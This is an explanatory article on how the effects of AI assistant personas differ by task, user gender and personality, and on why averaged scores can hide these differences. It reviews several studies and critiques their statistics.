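# Reporting the effects of AI assistant personas by user group

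## Personas, average scores and results by group

The persona of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Alexa is the consistent manner in which it answers, for example friendly, direct or extraverted. Companies choose this persona and sometimes change it. Whether a change is an improvement may depend on the user. Some people may get more done with a chatty assistant and others with a curt one, and a single average across all users does not show this difference.

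In an invented example, a company runs a help chatbot with a plain persona, and 60 per cent of its users solve their problem. The company then tries a friendly persona. The success rate rises by 20 points among half of the users, group A, and stays the same among the other half, group B. The company reports an average gain of 10 points, although neither group gained 10 points. If the friendly persona instead lowered group B's success rate by 10 points, the company would still report an average gain of 5 points, even though half of its users were worse off.

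| | Group A | Group B | Reported average | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | +20 | 0 | +10 | 20 |
| Second case | +20 | −10 | +5 | 30 |

Groups A and B are subgroups, meaning sets of users who share a trait such as gender, age, personality or experience. The effect of the persona within one subgroup is called a simple effect. The last column gives the interaction effect, a statistical term for the difference between the simple effects in two subgroups. When the persona helps one subgroup and harms the other, as in the second case, the interaction effect is called a crossover effect. The company reported an aggregate score, which is the average over all users.

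The average also depends on how large each subgroup is. If w is group A's share of the users, the average gain in the second case is 20w − 10(1 − w), or 30w − 10. That is 5 points when the groups are equal in size, zero when group A makes up a third of the users, and negative when its share is smaller. So a company could try the friendly persona on one set of customers, see a gain, and release it to another set where it does more harm than good, even though each group responds as before. This cannot happen in the first case, where the average gain is 20w, which is never negative.

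### How developers give an assistant a persona

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across a model's responses, such as agreeing with the user or showing empathy. It represents the model's behaviour as π(y | x, c), the probability of a response y given the user's question x and a system prompt c. A system prompt is a standing instruction the developer puts before the conversation. The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, so a developer can change them by rewriting the prompt or retraining the model.

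Rewriting the prompt is the easier way to change an assistant's persona. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers, offers sample prompts. The "professional" prompt specifies formal business usage and a cordial but transactional relationship with the user. The "efficient" prompt prohibits greetings, emojis, opinions and emotional language. The guide matches personas to tasks, recommending the professional one for legal and finance work and the efficient one for code generation. It includes no results by type of user.

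Training can shape a persona by changing the model itself. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the model learns at this stage to simulate many characters, and that later training (post-training) draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open method for shaping the Assistant's character through training. They describe it as more effective and better controlled than restrictive system prompts or activation steering (altering the model's internal signals while it runs).

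In spoken assistants, the persona also includes a voice. Amazon says it built the personality styles of its assistant Alexa+ on five dimensions: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality* (Tom's Guide) reports that users can pair a style with any of eight voices, four masculine and four feminine. Google was testing controls for the energy, warmth, formality and speed of Gemini's voice in July 2026, according to *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* (Pal, 2026).

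Users now make many of these choices themselves. ChatGPT has a default manner and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. According to OpenAI's help page, the choice affects how ChatGPT communicates but not what it can do. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains a separate menu that lets users ask for more or less warmth and enthusiasm.

Communication style is narrower than a persona. It covers only wording and tone, with the content of the answer held as constant as possible. This is hard to do. OpenAI's setting for less warmth is meant to keep answers equally long and complete, but in OpenAI's sample answers about preparing for a job interview, the neutral version advises the reader to research the company and confirm the logistics, and the warm version leaves out both. If readers of the neutral version did better at interviews, it would be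 unclear whether the tone or the extra advice was responsible. Experimenters try to avoid this problem by fixing the content. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had a friendly and a direct navigation chatbot convey the same core route guidance, and found no significant evidence that gender moderated the effect of style.

### What a benchmark averages over

Most published scores for AI models come from static benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, usually an answer key. Testers ask the model every question, score each answer (for example, 1 for right and 0 for wrong) and report the mean. A model that gets 830 of 1,000 questions right scores 83 per cent.

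Testers can use the same list to check whether a persona makes the model less accurate, by running the benchmark once with each system prompt and comparing the two mean scores. Because no people take part, the comparison can't show whether a person would understand the answer, believe it or give up halfway through. Testers can also sort the questions by subject or difficulty, but not by user.

This is an obstacle to disaggregated evaluation, which *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. The paper gives the example of a dataset with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every group A item right and every group B item wrong scores 90 per cent overall but zero for group B. Group labels on the items make it easy to calculate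 the separate scores, but a list of algebra problems can't be labelled by user group. To get results by group for a persona, evaluators first have to bring users into the test by recruiting them, drawing on records of real use or simulating them.

### Different answers and different results

Differential treatment means that the model gives different answers to different groups of users. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study, compared ChatGPT's answers to users with female-sounding and male-sounding names. In technology requests, simplified explanations were more common for female-sounding names, by 52.1 to 47.9 per cent, where an even split would mean no difference. In restaurant recommendations, emotive expressions were also more common for female-sounding names, by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. These differences are small, but they involve warmth and simplicity, which are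 common persona traits.

Differential effect means that the same model behaviour has different results for different groups. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives older examples from car safety and medicine, where the same impact or dose affected women and men differently. Women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side-impact crashes, and test dummies with typically female characteristics came into use only after researchers discovered this. Some drugs were tested in clinical trials with only male participants, and women later received overdoses.

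A tester can check for differential treatment without any users by sending the same question under many names and comparing the answers. Measuring differential effect requires outcomes from people. An assistant that gives everyone the same friendly answer would pass any test for differential treatment, but it could still produce the crossover effect in the invented example. Unequal treatment also doesn't show who is better off, because a simplified explanation may suit one reader and give another too little information.

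### Where reporting by group comes from

Researchers have broken down the results of face-recognition systems by race, gender and age since the early 2000s. The study that made the practice widely known is that of Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a face as male or female. The two existing collections of test photographs that they examined consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6 and 86.2 per cent). So they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each face by gender and skin type. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

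| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company could have truthfully advertised Microsoft's program as about 94 per cent accurate. Reporting its results by gender or skin tone alone would have helped only partly, because the error rate was 10.7 per cent for all women and 12.9 per cent for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women.

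Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether the pattern arose because the African parliaments had published worse photographs. They repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in pose and lighting and covered a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour alone caused the errors, since it may correlate with facial geometry or with ways of presenting gender that were rare in the programs' training data.

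Mitchell and colleagues proposed making such breakdowns routine. Their model card is a one- or two-page document, released with a model, that states the model's purpose and gives its results by group and by combination of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. One of their examples is a program that detects smiles. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, while among men as a whole it tended to miss real smiles. They acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and that datasets suitable for such evaluation were not yet common.

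Barocas and colleagues detail the choices involved in breaking down results by group, and several apply directly to personas. An evaluator must decide which groups to compare. Gender and race matter to many readers, but the evaluator has to ask people about them or infer them, and inference can be both inaccurate and offensive. Combining traits quickly leaves too few people in each group. The evaluator must also choose a source of data, partly based on cost. Existing datasets are cheap but often lack group labels, and records from a product in use may lack them too. Recruiting people directly is the most expensive option, but it best allows the evaluator to ask about group membership and to get enough people from each group.

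The choice of metric can also affect how large a disparity appears. In one example from Barocas and colleagues, a system wrongly rejects 1 per cent of women and 10 per cent of non-binary people, which can be reported as a gap of 9 percentage points or as a tenfold risk. Evaluators of a persona have a wider choice of metrics, since task success, satisfaction and time spent may not change together. Barocas and colleagues warn that people may experience a system differently even when the chosen metrics show no disparity.

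Development teams that evaluate their own systems often disclose nothing about the evaluation. By contrast, the newsroom ProPublica published its data, code and methods when it evaluated a program that predicts reoffending.

### What a result by group has to establish

The first question about a persona's results by subgroup is whether the difference between subgroups is real. Barocas and colleagues separate confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated beforehand, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns that may deserve a test. In their view, most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory. This distinction is easy to miss with interaction effects. Suppose a friendly persona produces a clear gain among women and an uncertain one among men. The researcher has two simple effects, but showing that they differ requires a test of the difference itself.

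Testing whether a persona's effects differ between groups may be expensive. A benchmark run needs a model and a list of questions, while this test needs enough people in every subgroup and a way to identify each person's subgroup.

Even a real, measurable difference between groups might not change which persona a company deploys. In the first invented case it would not, because group B does equally well with either persona, so the company can give everyone the friendly one. In the second case, a company that must choose one persona for everyone and looks only at average success would still choose the friendly one. If it can leave group B with the plain persona, the average gain rises from 5 points to 10. A company unwilling to make half of its users worse off would keep the plain persona as the default, even though the friendly one raises average success.

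## Experiments on style, task type and gender

Derner and colleagues tested their friendly and direct chatbots on only one kind of task, navigation, but a persona may also suit some tasks better than others. Someone who enjoys a chatty assistant when planning a holiday may find it tiresome when choosing a phone. Averaging results over tasks hides this kind of interaction effect, just as averaging over users does.

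### Three assistants on three tasks

Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026), in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, built three assistants on the same model, GPT-4.1, and changed only the system prompt. The assistants were extraverted (energetic, warm and proactive), conscientious (structured, methodical and careful) and neutral. Participants knew them only as Titan, Europa and Neptune, names that didn't reveal their personalities. The participants planned a six-day trip to Turkey on £1,000, chose a smartphone for £600 to £800, and checked claims about a three-day detox diet.

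Each of the 26 participants used each assistant once and did each task once, in varied pairings and orders. After every task they rated the assistant, including on "trust and delegation", which covers how far they trusted it and would rely on it. These were the mean ratings:

| Task | Extraverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Smartphone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
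| Detox diet | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |
| Average of the three tasks | 5.15 | 5.18 | 5.01 |

The three assistants have almost equal averages in the last row, but a different assistant came first in each task. The neutral assistant scored 1.12 points lower than the extraverted one for the trip and 1.22 points higher for the smartphone, which is a crossover with an interaction effect of 2.34 points.

The interaction between task and assistant was the strongest effect in the study (p = .037). If task and persona did not interact, a pattern this strong would still appear in about one study in 27. The interaction explained about 13 per cent of the variation in trust that the other factors in the analysis did not. The same assistants came first in the same tasks on the overall rating, but the p-value was just above the usual .05 threshold (p = .051).

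Each of the 26 participants saw only three of the nine combinations, so each rating in the table is an average over eight or nine people. Abukar and colleagues call the study exploratory and treat its weaker results as directional. Most participants were young, and many worked or studied in computing. Because 21 of them were men, the study provides little evidence about gender.

Participants' comments suggest some reasons the ratings differed. People planning a trip liked follow-up questions, but people who wanted a quick phone recommendation found them annoying. One participant who used the extraverted assistant to choose a phone had expected "more technical dialogue, less emotions". In the diet task, several people wanted links to research.

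The assistants' replies also differed in length. The extraverted assistant averaged 146 words per reply, the neutral one 115 and the conscientious one 90, so length may explain part of the result. The study measured only users' opinions, and nobody scored the answers for accuracy. This matters most in the diet task, where a user could trust the careful-sounding assistant even when it was wrong.

### Brainstorming, levels of personality and risk

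Open-ended work may not call for a sociable assistant, even though the extraverted assistant did best on the trip, the most open-ended of the three tasks. In *The Role of GenAI Conversation Style in Satisfaction and Competence Perceptions* (Brils, Saesen and Strese, 2025), 372 people brainstormed with an AI that had either a social or a task-oriented style. People were more satisfied with the process when the AI was task-oriented, and in creative tasks they also thought it was more competent.

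Brils and colleagues identify task context as a moderator, meaning that it changes the size or direction of an effect. This is another way of describing an interaction effect. Their experiment supports the idea that the task matters, but casts doubt on the simplest rule for matching personas to tasks. Satisfaction and perceived competence are both opinions, and people could be happier with a brainstorming session without having better ideas.

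They also tested whether the style effect depended on the user's experience with generative AI. It did not when people rated their own experience, but it may have when experience was measured by actual use, such as use of ChatGPT. The answer may therefore depend on how an evaluator defines an experienced user.

Developers can also vary how strongly an assistant expresses its persona. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) gave 150 people a travel-planning assistant that expressed its personality at a low, medium or high level, with 50 people at each level. They varied the "Big Five" traits together: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Participants then rated the assistant's intelligence, likeability and human-likeness, as well as their own enjoyment, trust and willingness to adopt it.

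The medium level scored significantly higher than the low level on all six ratings, but its lead over the high level was significant only for intelligence and likeability. Rahman and Desai describe an inverted U, with the best results in the middle, but for the other four ratings the evidence shows only that the medium level beat the low one. The experiment varied all five traits together, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also used one kind of task and collected only opinions, so it doesn't test whether the best level varies by task.

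The stakes of a task might matter too. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a University of Washington thesis by Su, tested this with 227 people. They read a high-risk or low-risk version of a story in which a woman asked a chatbot for advice on account security or on wearing a mask. The chatbot answered in a supportive or a precise style. Participants then rated their trust in it and how likely they would be to follow its advice in her place.

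The supportive style raised emotional trust, the sense that the chatbot cared, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The precise style raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.26 points, but this effect was not quite significant. Su had predicted that both effects would be stronger when the risk was high. Neither interaction with risk was significant (p = .17 for emotional trust and .14 for trust in competence), and the precise style's advantage looked smaller under high risk.

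This is weak evidence against an interaction because the comparison was confounded. Anna was in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk versions and a college senior in the low-risk ones, so her age changed along with the risk. The supportive answers were also much longer and included questions about her worries. Participants read Anna's conversation with the chatbot and had no task of their own, so the study measured their intentions rather than their behaviour.

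### Assertive and hesitant writing suggestions

*The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest test of gender in this section. Participants wrote an email asking a manager for a promotion. One group wrote alone, while the other two received sentence completions from GPT-4, in either a self-assured or a hesitant style. The researchers chose this task because it calls for assertiveness, and earlier work describes men's speech in Western workplaces as more assertive. They expected the hesitant suggestions to make women and non-binary people feel more included, at least compared with men.

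The researchers preregistered the design, putting it on record in advance, and analysed data from 738 people, 48.9 per cent of whom were men. The comparison group was almost entirely women, with a few people who were non-binary or described their gender in another way.

The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed with each statement about the assistant or reported a lot of control or ownership. The interaction effect is the change from hesitant to self-assured among women and non-binary people, minus the same change among men.

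| | Men, hesitant | Men, self-assured | Women and non-binary, hesitant | Women and non-binary, self-assured | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant made for people like me | 65.1 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 68.6 | +2.4 |
| Assistant sounded like me | 42.8 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 | −1.1 |
| Control while writing | 61.1 | 48.0 | 61.2 | 49.0 | +0.9 |
| Control over the final message | 73.0 | 59.6 | 80.2 | 70.7 | +3.9 |
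| The message is mine | 55.6 | 41.4 | 53.5 | 44.1 | +4.8 |

Both groups felt less in control with the self-assured suggestions and were less inclined to call the message their own. The assistant's style had no significant effect on inclusion. None of the interaction effects was significant, and women and non-binary people did not prefer the hesitant assistant.

Kadoma and colleagues also recorded people's behaviour. The AI wrote 55 per cent of the text on average when its suggestions were self-assured, and 45 per cent when they were hesitant. Style did not significantly affect the length of the email or the time people took, and gender made no significant difference to any of the three measures. These measures go beyond questionnaire answers, but they don't cover performance, because nobody assessed which emails were more likely to win a promotion.

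A follow-up regression indicates how large an interaction effect the experiment could have missed. It combines the answers on control and ownership into one agency score on a five-point scale. The self-assured style lowered this score by 0.24 points among women and non-binary people. The estimated difference in that effect between the groups was 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.13, so the 95 per cent range runs from about −0.21 to +0.31. The data are therefore compatible with no interaction, but also with one as large as the style effect.

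The paper's one positive finding about gender, from the same regression, was that feeling included went together with a sense of agency more strongly among women and non-binary people than among men. For someone who let the AI write half of the email, one extra point of inclusion went with about 0.47 points more agency among women and non-binary people, and 0.27 among men. Participants reported inclusion after the task and the researchers did not assign it, so the finding does not show that the two groups responded differently to a persona. The researchers label the analysis exploratory and say the role of gender needs further work.

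### The gender of the assistant

An assistant can also seem male or female, whatever the user's gender. In *Gender and task alignment influences the credibility of feminine but not masculine AI assistants*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) asked people to judge assistants that appeared male or female and performed a stereotypically masculine or feminine task. They measured credibility, which combines competence, trustworthiness and goodwill.

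People showed no overall preference for female assistants. Assistants that seemed very feminine were most credible on stereotypically feminine tasks and least credible on stereotypically masculine ones. The credibility of assistants that seemed masculine did not depend on the task.

This is an interaction between a feature of the persona and the task, so it belongs with the evidence on task type. It does not show that women and men judged the assistants differently. A company whose customers found a feminine voice less credible for, say, car repair would have learned about their stereotypes, but it would still need to compare female and male customers to know whether both groups held them. Videira and DeAndrea also measured perceived credibility, which is a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

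### Four weeks with a text or voice chatbot

The experiments described above all involved brief use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. Of the 2,539 American adults who enrolled, 981 finished, exchanging more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT in total.

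The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or any topic the user liked). Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

The two voice conditions differed only in their prompts. The engaging voice was prompted to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions, and the neutral voice to be "formal, composed, and efficient". The prompts changed the content of the messages as well as the tone of voice, so the conditions also compared personas. An automated classifier labelled 43 per cent of the engaging voice's messages empathetic, against 29 per cent of the neutral voice's.

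The trial did not measure task performance. Participants did rate the chatbot at the end, for example on trust and empathy, but the four main outcomes came from questionnaires about their own lives:

- loneliness, such as feeling left out or lacking companionship
- socialising, measured by the number of relatives and friends the person had contact with or could turn to
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as feeling unable to bear losing access
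- problematic use, such as losing sleep or failing to cut down.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the researchers reported that the effects of voice depended on how long people used the chatbot each day. The next table shows each voice's effect compared with text at average daily use, in points on the questionnaire scale, and then how much that effect changed with each extra standard deviation of use (a measure of how widely people's use varied).

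| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice, average use | Change with more use | Engaging voice, average use | Change with more use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.039 | +0.011 | −0.032 | +0.002 |
| Socialising (0–5) | +0.008 | −0.055 | +0.023 | −0.014 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.072 | +0.026 | −0.111 | +0.005 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.027 | +0.028 | −0.037 | +0.002 |

At average daily use, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. The neutral voice's advantage shrank as daily use increased. Its effect on problematic use, relative to text, was −0.027 + 0.028z, where z is the number of standard deviations by which a person's daily use exceeded the average. The advantage disappeared at z = 1, and at z = 2 the neutral voice was associated with about 0.03 points more problematic use and about 0.1 points less socialising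 than text. The engaging voice's effects barely changed with daily use.

These differences are tiny on scales of four to six points. The relevant comparison for choosing a persona is between the two voices, which never differed by more than 0.04 points at average use.

In the paper's later abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The earlier findings seem to have been fragile because the standard errors in the first version's tables were too small. With about 327 people in each group and a residual spread of 0.396 points, the standard error for a difference in loneliness should be 0.396 × √(2/327), or about 0.031. The table gives 0.014, which is the result if each person counts five times, once for each week of data. With correct standard errors, the neutral voice's changes with daily use would be only about 1.4 standard errors, and significance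 usually requires about two. Another model in the first version accounts for repeated answers from the same person and shows no significant effect of either voice.

A companion report from OpenAI and MIT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also links both voices to less loneliness, dependence and problematic use after controlling for time spent. It analyzes the same trial, so it is not independent support. Controlling for time also gives up some of the benefit of random assignment, because time spent was partly a result of the voice. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot about 1.9 minutes a day longer than people with text.

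The finding that appears in both versions is that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a published commentary, argues that lonelier people may simply have used the chatbot more. It also points out that average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, which makes a large effect on loneliness less plausible.

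The commentary proposes analysing each person's change in loneliness instead of the final score. The regressions already include the starting score, and with that score included, both methods give the same estimate for use. The reverse explanation would still be possible, because someone whose month went badly may have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more, which a starting score can't capture.

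### Women, men and the chatbot's voice

Among those who finished the trial, women socialised less with other people than men did, after the researchers allowed for how much each person had socialised at the start. This result combines all the chatbots, so it does not show that any voice affected women and men differently.

The trial also doesn't show that chatbots caused the gap, because it had no group without a chatbot. Women's and men's social lives might have diverged over those four weeks anyway, perhaps because of holidays. The lack of such a group matters less for comparing the voices, since random assignment makes the people in each condition similar.

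In each voice condition, the researchers assigned half of the participants a ChatGPT voice resembling a man's and the other half one resembling a woman's. Participants whose chatbot had a voice of the other gender ended the trial 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more emotionally dependent (p < .001 for both). These differences are larger than any of the voice effects in the table above.

This is an interaction effect between the user's gender and the voice's gender. Suppose a mismatch adds 0.17 points of loneliness for everyone. Switching from a female to a male voice then raises loneliness by 0.17 points for women and lowers it by 0.17 points for men, so the effect of the switch differs between them by 0.34 points. On these figures, giving everyone the same voice would leave either the women or the men lonelier than a matching voice would.

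The finding about gender was exploratory, because the researchers' two preregistered questions covered only the mode and type of conversation. They also examined many other characteristics, including age, attachment style, emotional avoidance and past chatbot use, and testing so many often produces some significant results by chance. They say that establishing causes would need further controlled experiments. The later abstract does not mention gender. The result justifies a preregistered test of voice gender, but it is a weak reason to change a product.

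In the first version, the engaging voice reduced dependence more, compared with text, among people who were already more dependent on the chatbot. The estimated effect was 0.076 − 0.132d, where d is the person's dependence score at the end of the first week. That is a reduction of about 0.06 points for someone at the bottom of the scale (d = 1) and 0.32 points for someone at d = 3. The companion report describes the same pattern. This is an interaction without a crossover, since the effect has the same sign for both people, so a company would have no reason to offer them different voices. The figures also come from the tables with standard errors that look too small, and the "starting" score already reflects a week with the assigned chatbot.

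### Task type or gender

There are more positive results for task type than for gender, but gender has been tested better. Abukar and colleagues, Brils and colleagues, and Videira and DeAndrea all found that the effect of a persona depended on the task. Their personas and tasks differed, so a single quirk of design is less likely to explain all three results. But they measured only opinions, and the one crossover with detailed figures comes from 26 people. Su's larger experiment found no significant interaction with risk.

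In a preregistered experiment, Kadoma and colleagues found no interaction between communication style and the user's gender, either in people's opinions or in their use of the suggestions, though the experiment can't exclude a modest one. The result for voices of the other gender in the four-week trial suggests an interaction, but it concerns the voice's gender, not whether its manner is warm or terse. A developer deciding how friendly an assistant should be therefore has somewhat more reason to compare tasks than to compare women with men. Comparing tasks is also usually easier, because the request often reveals the task, whereas the developer has to ask for the user's gender or guess it.

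The four-week trial could support a much larger test of task type. It tested the engaging and neutral voices in each of three types of conversation, with about 109 people per combination, compared with eight or nine in the study by Abukar and colleagues. The main regressions in the first version estimate the effects of voice and conversation type separately, and do not test whether the better voice depends on the type of conversation.

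## AI personalities matched with human personalities

A persona might also suit some personalities better than others, whatever the task or the user's gender. In the largest experiment on this question, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 1,258 Americans to make online advertisements with an AI agent. They tested whether the agent's best persona depended on the user's personality, and measured the quality of people's work as well as their opinions.

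### Making and rating the ads

The participants answered ten questions about their Big Five traits. Rahman and Desai varied the same traits in their travel assistant, except that they used emotional stability where Ju and Aral use its opposite, neuroticism. Each participant then had 40 minutes to make as many ads as possible for a think tank's annual report. They shared an on-screen workspace with an agent built on GPT-4o, which could chat, rewrite the text, choose pictures and generate new ones, but could not submit an ad. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a human or an AI.

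The prompt set each of the agent's five traits high or low at random, which makes 32 possible personas with about 39 people each. Ju and Aral compare one trait at a time, so their groups are much larger. To estimate the effect of a conscientious agent, for example, they compare the roughly 630 people whose agent was high on conscientiousness with the roughly 630 whose agent was low. Because the prompts varied the traits independently, high levels of the other four are about equally common in both groups.

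The participants and their agents made 7,266 ads. A separate group of 1,168 Americans rated 40 ads each, so every ad had at least three ratings. They scored the text, the picture and their own likelihood of clicking from 1 to 7. Averaged over all participants, extraverted agents led to better text and conscientious agents to worse text.

Ju and Aral then ran 1,152 of the ads on the social network X in early 2025, together with ads made by pairs of humans. They divided the ads among 400 campaigns, each aimed at its own set of American postcodes so that the audiences did not overlap. The ads appeared nearly five million times. Ads whose text the raters scored one standard deviation higher had a 7.0 per cent higher click-through rate (the share of appearances that led to a click). Ads whose pictures scored one standard deviation higher had a 3.9 per cent, or $0.30, lower cost per click.

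The field test links text quality to clicks, which supports using the ratings as a measure of quality, but it does not link personality pairings to clicks. The implied commercial effect of a pairing is also modest. If a bad pairing lowered text quality by 0.39 standard deviations, the association between quality and clicks would predict about 2.7 per cent fewer clicks, or 973 instead of 1,000.

### Twenty-five interaction effects

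Ju and Aral estimate the interaction effects with a regression of this form:

quality = constant + Σ βₕTₕ + Σ βₐTₐ + Σ Σ βₕₐTₕTₐ

Tₕ is the person's score on a human trait, from 0 to 1. Tₐ is 1 if the agent was high on an AI trait and 0 if it was low. The last term multiplies each of the five human traits by each of the five AI traits, which gives 25 interaction coefficients, βₕₐ. Each one measures how much the effect of an AI trait changes as a person's score on a human trait goes from 0 to 1.

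If no pairing mattered, 25 tests at the 5 per cent threshold would still produce an average of 1.25 significant results by chance. Ju and Aral therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a threshold for each. For 25 tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05 × 1/25 = 0.002, the next below 0.05 × 2/25 = 0.004, and so on up to 0.05. The largest p-value that meets its own threshold becomes the cut-off, and that result counts as significant along with all those ranked before it. If 20 results pass, on average no more than one of them should be false.

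The stricter Bonferroni correction would apply a significance threshold of 0.002 to each of the 25 tests, to limit the chance of even one false finding. Ju and Aral decided against this kind of correction because it would miss more real effects. That is reasonable for a broad search, but a company planning to rely on one pairing needs to know whether its effect is real, and the Benjamini-Hochberg correction does not guarantee that for any single result.

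Ten of the 25 pairings passed for at least one of the three ratings, none of them with a neurotic agent. In the table, a plus means that the AI trait had a more favourable effect on people with more of the human trait, and a minus means a less favourable one.

| Human trait | Open agent | Conscientious agent | Extraverted agent | Agreeable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | | + text | | − text |
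| Conscientiousness | + picture | + text | | − text |
| Extraversion | | − text, picture, clicking | + text | |
| Agreeableness | − picture | | − text | |
| Neuroticism | | − clicking | | |

When Ju and Aral combined the three ratings into one score, these were the largest results, all with corrected p-values of .002 or less:

| Person | Agent | Interaction coefficient | In standard deviations of ad quality |
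|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | −0.670 | −0.39 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | −0.525 | −0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | −0.424 | −0.26 |

Each participant made about 5.8 ads, all with the same agent, so those ads are not independent evidence about the pairing. The November 2025 version of the paper clusters its standard errors by ad, which accounts for several people rating the same ad but not for one person making several ads. If two ads by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the correct standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large. The August 2026 version also analyses individual ratings, and its standard errors will be too small unless they account for who made each ad. Correcting for multiple tests does not fix p-values that are too small for this reason.

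### From an interaction effect to a simple effect

In their abstract, Ju and Aral write that extraverted humans with conscientious AI "produced the lowest quality ads". The coefficient of −0.670 shows only that a conscientious agent had a worse effect on extraverts than on introverts. That could be true even if the agent helped both groups, so the coefficient doesn't establish the abstract's claim.

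The figure of −0.39 standard deviations is the expected difference in ad quality between the most extraverted person the scale allows and the least extraverted. Most people are much closer together, since the standard deviation of extraversion among the participants was 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. Between someone one standard deviation above the average and someone one below it, the expected difference in ad quality is 0.42 × 0.39, or about 0.16 standard deviations, which is roughly a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale.

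To learn whether the conscientious agent harms extraverts, a reader needs its simple effect on them. This is the agent's own coefficient plus all five interaction coefficients, each multiplied by the person's score on that trait. An earlier paper on the same experiment, from March 2025, gives the numbers for text quality. There, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, use a linear model in points on the seven-point scale. The effect of a conscientious rather than an unconscientious agent is:

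−0.628 + 0.261 × openness + 0.392 × conscientiousness − 0.406 × extraversion + 0.047 × agreeableness − 0.168 × neuroticism + terms for age and gender

The first number, −0.628, applies to someone who scores zero on every trait, and hardly anyone does. For a participant with average scores, the sum before the age and gender terms is −0.41. If only extraversion changes, the results are as follows:

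| Person's extraversion | Effect of the conscientious agent on text, before age and gender terms |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average (0.34) | −0.32 |
| Average (0.55) | −0.41 |
| One standard deviation above average (0.76) | −0.49 |

The age and gender terms are equal for any two people of the same age and gender, so they don't affect the 0.17-point gap between the first and last rows. They could move all three rows up or down, even past zero. But in the later version, conscientious agents lowered text quality on average, so negative values are more likely for a typical participant. If the values are negative, the agent lowered text quality for both introverts and extraverts, but more for extraverts, and a developer concerned with text quality should avoid the conscientious persona for both.

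The same sum casts doubt on some of the apparently good pairings. In the March paper, Ju and Aral describe the harm from a conscientious agent as "reversed" when the human is conscientious or open. Yet for someone with the highest possible conscientiousness and average scores otherwise, the sum is still −0.32 before adding the age and gender terms, so a positive interaction effect may only mean less harm. MIT Sloan's press release about the study, *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), goes further and lists conscientious people with conscientious AI among the pairings with "the most highly rated text and/or images". The regression coefficients don't rank pairings in this way.

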